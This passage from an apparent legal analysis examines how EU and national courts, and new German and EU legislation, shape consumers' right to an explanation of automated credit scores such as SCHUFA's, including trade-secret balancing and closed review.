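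Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably already entitles people to such evidence, including a chance to query the model with different data. The CJEU's judgment does not go that far. It requires an explanation, and Article 22(3) lets a person present new facts to a human reviewer, but neither obliges a controller to train a hundred alternative models.

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, goes further and calls technical explanations in credit scoring a "regulatory fiction", meaning formal compliance that gives consumers nothing they can use. He wants lenders to justify their decisions as a court does, with the facts, the relevant legal and contractual rules, and an argument connecting them. He argues that since we do not ask judges for a record of their neurons firing, we should not ask banks for the equivalent.

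Górski is right that explaining how a score came about does not show that it was a good reason to refuse someone a phone contract. The applicant in the example might reasonably ask why moving house should count against her at all, and the judges did not clearly require an answer to that. But his claim that numerical weights are useless to consumers seems too strong, at least for a simple score, where she can see from the figure of 80 that the default alone lowered her score by more than the 50 points she was short. Justifications also have a weakness, as CK's case shows, because a lender can write a persuasive one afterwards, whatever the machine did. CK already had an account that did not match the result, and she needed the procedure "actually applied".

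### Trade secrets and closed review

The Advocate General expected few conflicts between the right to explanation and trade secrecy. He reasoned that the legislature had already done most of the balancing, because data subjects have no right to algorithms they could not understand. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell likewise thought counterfactuals were less likely to expose trade secrets than other explanations.

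That is plausible for a large neural network but much less so for a simple score. The 2017 paper defines a counterfactual explanation as stating both the score a person received and the score she would have received if a given fact had been different. Three such explanations to one customer would disclose the entire formula here. She scored 490, and would have scored 570 without the default, 520 with one extra address instead of two, and 495 with seven years of history instead of six. The weights are therefore 80 for a default, 30 for each extra address and 5 for each year of history, and working backwards from 490 gives the starting value of 600.

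Real systems group values into bands and combine factors in more complex ways, so a competitor would need more answers. An agency can also leave out the numbers and say only that the applicant would have passed without the default. But more useful explanations reveal more, and some agencies will have a serious argument that an intelligible explanation would disclose a trade secret.

The Court addressed the conflict between the right to explanation and trade secrets in paragraphs 67 to 76. It noted that data protection is not an absolute right and must be balanced proportionately against other rights. It cited Recital 63, which rules out a total refusal to provide information, and added that the controller should, where possible, choose a way of communicating that does not infringe the rights of others.

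For the remaining conflicts, the Court relied on *Norra Stockholm Bygg*, a 2023 case about personal data as evidence in court. It had held in that case that a national court may examine the data, weigh the interests, and then let the other side see all or part of it. Under paragraph 74, the same applies to trade secrets in an explanation. A controller that believes the information contains secrets must give the "allegedly protected" information to the competent data protection authority or court, which decides how much the data subject may see. Because of this closed review, a controller can no longer settle the matter by asserting secrecy.

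The Court also held, in paragraph 75, that a member state cannot fix in advance the result of a balancing exercise that EU law requires case by case. Article 15(1)(h) therefore rules out a provision like Austria's section 4(6), which excludes access "as a rule". Those words left room for exceptions, but the provision was still incompatible, which suggests that even a statutory presumption in favour of secrecy goes too far.

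### What the judges left open

The Court did not specify who must start a closed review. Read literally, the judgment requires a controller to send its secrets to an authority or court as soon as it wants to withhold them, even if the data subject has not complained. But *Norra Stockholm Bygg* concerned a lawsuit already under way, and the Court set no deadline or procedure for a controller that has only received a letter from a customer. If the duty arises only once a case is pending, it does not help a person who gives up after the first refusal.

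The Court of Justice also did not explain how to balance trade secrets against the right to an explanation. It invoked proportionality and ruled out a total refusal, but did not say how serious commercial harm must be to outweigh a person's need to know, or whether an applicant should be told a weight like the 80 points in the example. The Vienna court had asked for a list of what CK must receive even if the rest is reviewed in private. It had also warned that a private review could leave her unable to check or contest the agency's account. The Court of Justice gave no such list and left the Vienna court to decide what the agency had to tell her.

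## Who can claim an explanation and what firms may withhold since the ruling

After the CJEU confirmed the right to an explanation in February 2025, the highest courts in Austria and Germany had to decide who can claim it and how much a credit agency must disclose. Both courts have been fairly strict about who can claim. A person has no right to an explanation of a bad score unless someone relied on it in a decision that affected her.

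### A concrete decision in Austria

Austria's data protection authority at first left open whether a person could claim an explanation when there was no automated decision. On 11 March 2025, twelve days after the CJEU's ruling, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025) wrote to the credit agencies' trade association that an explanation was due "at any rate" where there was an automated decision.

The Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) has since ruled that out. Its judgment of 11 June 2026 concerned a consumer who had asked a credit agency for information in April 2021. The Federal Administrative Court had found that a mail-order company looked up the consumer's score on 14 April 2019. Such companies may check customers before letting them pay by invoice or in instalments, and a bad result can lead to an automatic refusal. The lower court thought this was enough, because the score was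 generally a decisive factor in how the agency's clients treated their customers.

The agency appealed. It asked whether the right had to relate to a particular decision, or whether it was enough that the agency might have contributed to one "somehow, somewhere, at some time". The Verwaltungsgerichtshof sided with the agency and set the judgment aside. The lower court had described what a mail-order company could do with a score, but had not established whether this company had made any decision about this consumer or what effect any such decision had. In a ruling of 17 December 2025 (Ro 2023/04/0029), the Verwaltungsgerichtshof had already rejected the view that a mere possibility of harm is enough.

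CK would easily meet this test because a phone operator turned her down. The test is harder to meet for someone who finds an old query in her file and cannot remember, or never knew, what the company did with the answer. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof did not say how she should prove what the company did.

### A presumption for refused applicants in Germany

Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided four SCHUFA cases (I ZR 227/25 to I ZR 230/25) on 21 October 2026 with almost identical reasoning, according to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026).

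In October 2023, SCHUFA sent one claimant a letter listing the scores it had given its clients about him over the previous year. The lawyer Pfitzer writes in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (2026) that the probabilities of payment SCHUFA had reported to a single bank ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 percent, and that the letter did not explain the difference. The claimant sued for an explanation of how SCHUFA had calculated his scores. He lost on this point in the regional court in Chemnitz but partly won in the higher regional court in Dresden in October 2025.

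The Dresden judges considered it irrelevant whether a score had harmed the claimant. The Federal Court disagreed and applied the test from the CJEU's SCHUFA ruling, under which a third party must have relied heavily on the score. The right to an explanation does not depend on whether the automated decision was lawful.

In principle the claimant has to prove this reliance, although he can hardly know how a bank makes its decisions. The Federal Court therefore invoked the principle of effectiveness, under which people must be able to enforce their EU rights in practice. The claimant needs to show only that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that, around the same time, the company or an affiliated one made an unfavourable decision about a contract with him. The court then presumes that the company relied heavily on the score, and SCHUFA has to cast doubt on that.

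Six higher regional courts had required more. OLG Nürnberg (2025), the higher regional court in Nuremberg, had held that a score is not an automated decision if the recipient treats it as one criterion among several and has real freedom to depart from it. Banks could nearly always say that they had this freedom. The Federal Court also rejected the objection that banking law requires banks to assess creditworthiness themselves, because that duty does not show how much weight they give the score in practice.

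The presumption puts the burden on the party that can more easily find out what happened. A lower court, the regional court in Bayreuth, had already made this point in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (LG Bayreuth, 2025), noting that SCHUFA has contracts with the companies that request scores and could have asked them. Because these companies pay for the scores, the court presumed that they rely on them, but it still went through the list of queries with the claimant to establish which ones had ended in a refusal. It also thought that even a good score might be only one factor in larger credit decisions. SCHUFA may therefore find the presumption easier to rebut when a bank has turned down a mortgage than when a shop has refused payment by invoice.

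The presumption does not apply to a score that SCHUFA never sends to third parties. The man's letter also gave him a "base score" of 20.22 percent, which SCHUFA says it calculates only to inform consumers. The Federal Court held that if this is true, no third party can have relied on the score, and he has no right to have it explained. The Dresden court must now establish the facts.

This could leave people without an explanation of the score they are most likely to look up. But the Bayreuth court had understood that SCHUFA starts from the base score and adjusts it up or down for the client's line of business. If SCHUFA works that way, explaining a score it sent to a bank may require explaining the base score too.

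### The objection that transparency comes too late

Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, a commentary for the digital rights site netzpolitik.org, welcomes the presumption as a "lightning and thunder rule". If SCHUFA sends a score and a refusal promptly follows, the court assumes that the score caused the refusal. Hubrig thinks this ends the practice of the bank and SCHUFA each referring people to the other.

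Hubrig objects that the Federal Court has limited the right to people who have already suffered a disadvantage, such as missing out on a loan or a flat. People should be able to question the systems that govern their lives before those systems exclude them, Hubrig argues, and the ruling turns a means of controlling one's own data into a way of limiting damage afterwards.

That account of the effect is accurate, but the Federal Court is not solely responsible, since it took the requirement of reliance from the CJEU. The words "at least" in Article 15 would have supported a broader right, but neither supreme court read them that way. Before applying for anything, people can still ask for their data and have mistakes corrected, but they have no right under Article 15 to learn how SCHUFA weighs the data. They may therefore not find out in time whether cancelling a credit card, for example, would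 help.

Three weeks before the judgments, Janal (2026) made a broader accusation in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*. Janal wrote that German civil courts had mostly continued as usual after the CJEU's rulings, defending their old case law with new arguments and failing to make EU law effective. The six appeal courts' demands on claimants support this to some extent. The Federal Court's presumption at least partly answers the criticism, since it rests on the principle that Janal accused the courts of neglecting.

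### What SCHUFA must explain

SCHUFA groups its information into "data types", which Rijo lists as general data (such as date of birth, gender and number of addresses), past payment defaults, credit activity in the previous year, use of credit, length of credit history and, in some circumstances, address data. The 2023 letters gave a risk rating for each type, on a scale with "++" at the top.

The Federal Court held that, if there was an automated decision, such a table is not enough. SCHUFA must explain the criteria it uses for each rating and how it weighs the data types against one another. It must also explain obviously puzzling results, such as widely differing scores for the same person. As under the CJEU's ruling, it does not have to disclose a complex formula.

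In 2014 the same court let SCHUFA keep its weights secret, so this is a considerable change. It is less clear how precise the explanation has to be. It may be enough for SCHUFA to write that past defaults count far more than the length of a person's credit history, or it may have to give figures. A claimant who wants to know why one bank received both 2 and 22 percent would probably need something closer to figures.

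SCHUFA had also objected in general terms that such explanations would disclose a trade secret. The Federal Court rejected the objection because even a genuine trade secret has to go through the balancing that the CJEU requires. An agency that wants to withhold information will therefore have to specify what is secret and what harm its disclosure would cause, because the competing interests cannot be weighed without those details.

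The Datenschutzbehörde had told Austrian agencies much the same in its circular of March 2025. It expected a high standard of explanation. A general description of the scoring method would probably not be enough, and the explanation had to address the person's own case. An agency that claims trade secrecy must, where necessary, give the information to the authority for closed review. The authority added that it could fine agencies that withheld an explanation or failed to cooperate. The circular sets no deadline for submitting secrets, so it leaves unclear whether an agency must submit them as soon as a customer writes to it.

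### Why SCHUFA won its appeals

Despite this reasoning, SCHUFA won all four appeals. The Federal Court set aside the parts of the Dresden judgments that went against SCHUFA and sent the cases back, for two reasons. The Dresden judges had never examined whether a third party relied on the scores. They had also ordered SCHUFA to disclose the weighting of the criteria that influence the score "most strongly" and to explain the score's "informative value" (*Aussagekraft*), and the Federal Court found both expressions too vague. It added that the GDPR gives no right to information on how scientifically sound a scoring model is.

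According to Hubrig, SCHUFA celebrated the result in a press release because the court had overturned judgments that favoured consumers. The ruling does help SCHUFA, which owes no explanation to people whose scores had no consequences. The four claimants also have to rewrite their requests and argue their cases again. But if the claimants can show that a refusal followed a score, the Dresden court will have to apply reasoning that is much less favourable to SCHUFA.

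In April 2025, the Bayreuth court had avoided the problem of vague wording by ordering SCHUFA to list the data used for each score that had counted against the claimant and to state, for every item, what the score would have been without it. The claimant had applied unsuccessfully to a series of banks for consumer loans of around 2,500 to 3,000 euros. The order applied the CJEU's remark about counterfactual statements in a form that SCHUFA can calculate and a bailiff can check.

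The court also ordered SCHUFA to group similar items that make no difference individually and to give the score without the whole group, because removing items one at a time can hide their effect. For example, if a formula deducts the same amount for two unpaid bills as for one, removing either bill leaves the score unchanged, but removing both raises it.

On secrecy, the Bayreuth judges reasoned that a formula is useful to a competitor but not to an applicant. They saw no sign that item-by-item results would let anyone rebuild SCHUFA's system. That seems too confident for a simple score, where a few such results reveal every weight, as the worked score showed. More convincingly, they suggested that SCHUFA's market position depends less on its software than on the many companies that regularly report data to it, which a competitor cannot copy from an explanation. SCHUFA itself had announced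 that it would provide comparable information in future.

The court also awarded the claimant 3,000 euros for the powerlessness she felt at not knowing which data counted against her. It accepted that she would quite probably not have received a loan even if SCHUFA had followed the rules.

### Section 37a of the German Federal Data Protection Act

Since 20 November 2026, a new provision has required German scoring companies to disclose more than the Federal Court derived from the GDPR. The German parliament's legal affairs committee added section 37a to a consumer credit bill in April 2026 and gave its reasons in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026). The section replaces the scoring provision that the Wiesbaden court had doubted in the SCHUFA case, and creates an exception from the prohibition in Article 22(1). In return,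 companies that produce scores must tell a person on request, normally within a month:

- which of her personal data and which criteria they used;
- how they weighted the categories of criteria, and the individual criteria against each other, that influence the score most strongly;
- the informative value of her particular score;
- the scores they produced and who received them.

They have to store this information for a year, so the Austrian consumer who asked in 2021 about a query from 2019 might have been too late even under this rule.

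The second and third items use the expressions that the Federal Court found too vague in the Dresden order. They still bind companies as part of a statute, but a court may again find them too vague if a claimant copies them into a lawsuit, so she will have to specify what information she wants. The committee suggested that a company could express informative value as a Gini coefficient, which measures how well a score separates people who pay from people who don't. But that figure describes the whole scoring system, while the section concerns the individual's score. The claimant would probably learn more from the committee's other suggestion, which was to compare her score with those of other parts of the population.

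Section 37a does not mention trade secrets, so its wording requires a company to disclose the most important weights even if they are secret. An agency could object that the CJEU requires case-by-case balancing and that a legislature may not decide the balance in advance for either the consumer or the company. But Article 22 of the GDPR requires a legislature that authorises automated decisions to provide safeguards, and the committee presented the disclosure duty as one of them. No supreme court has ruled on this yet.

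It is also uncertain whether the section helps people who have not yet been refused. The duty applies to anyone who produces the kind of scores the section covers, and its text does not mention an unfavourable decision. But Germany's data protection authorities concluded in a joint decision of 26 November that the section applies directly only to automated decisions (Datenschutzkonferenz, *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten*, 2026). If courts combine that view with the Federal Court's definition, Hubrig's objection will also apply to the new right.

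The section also bans some inputs, which may help consumers more than explaining them would. Scores under the new exception may not use age, sex, name, address data, social media data or payments into and out of bank accounts. The Bayreuth court had doubted whether "address data" in the claimant's request included the number of times a person has moved, so agencies may still try to deduct points for frequent moves.

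Section 37a lets people contest a decision and have a human decide. The committee estimated that about 20,000 people a year would do so and that a company would spend 15 minutes on each case. Because that includes finding the data and writing the reply, it leaves little time to seriously reconsider the decision.

### The AI Act and the proposed change to Article 22

Article 86 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 gives people an express right to explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk AI system, a category that includes most systems for assessing creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

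The right in Article 86 differs from the GDPR's in two ways that matter for credit scoring. The decision need not be solely automated, so a bank cannot refuse an explanation just because an employee looked at the file. And the person claims the explanation from the organisation that used the system, normally the bank, which may know little about how an agency produced the score. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, and EU or national law can restrict it. Scores from a simple formula that people wrote by hand may also fall outside it, because the formula may not count as AI under the act.

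Under the act's original timetable, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Article 86 depends on those rules, so if they are postponed, it is doubtful whether a refused borrower can rely on it until they apply.

In the same month, the Commission proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a statement of when a company may make them. The three permitted grounds would remain, but a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would help banks more than credit agencies, which usually have no contract with the people they score. The Bayreuth court refused to apply the contract exception to SCHUFA for that reason.

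The proposal would make automated decisions easier to justify but keep the Article 15 duty to explain them. As of December 2026, it is not law, and the Council appears to have dropped it.
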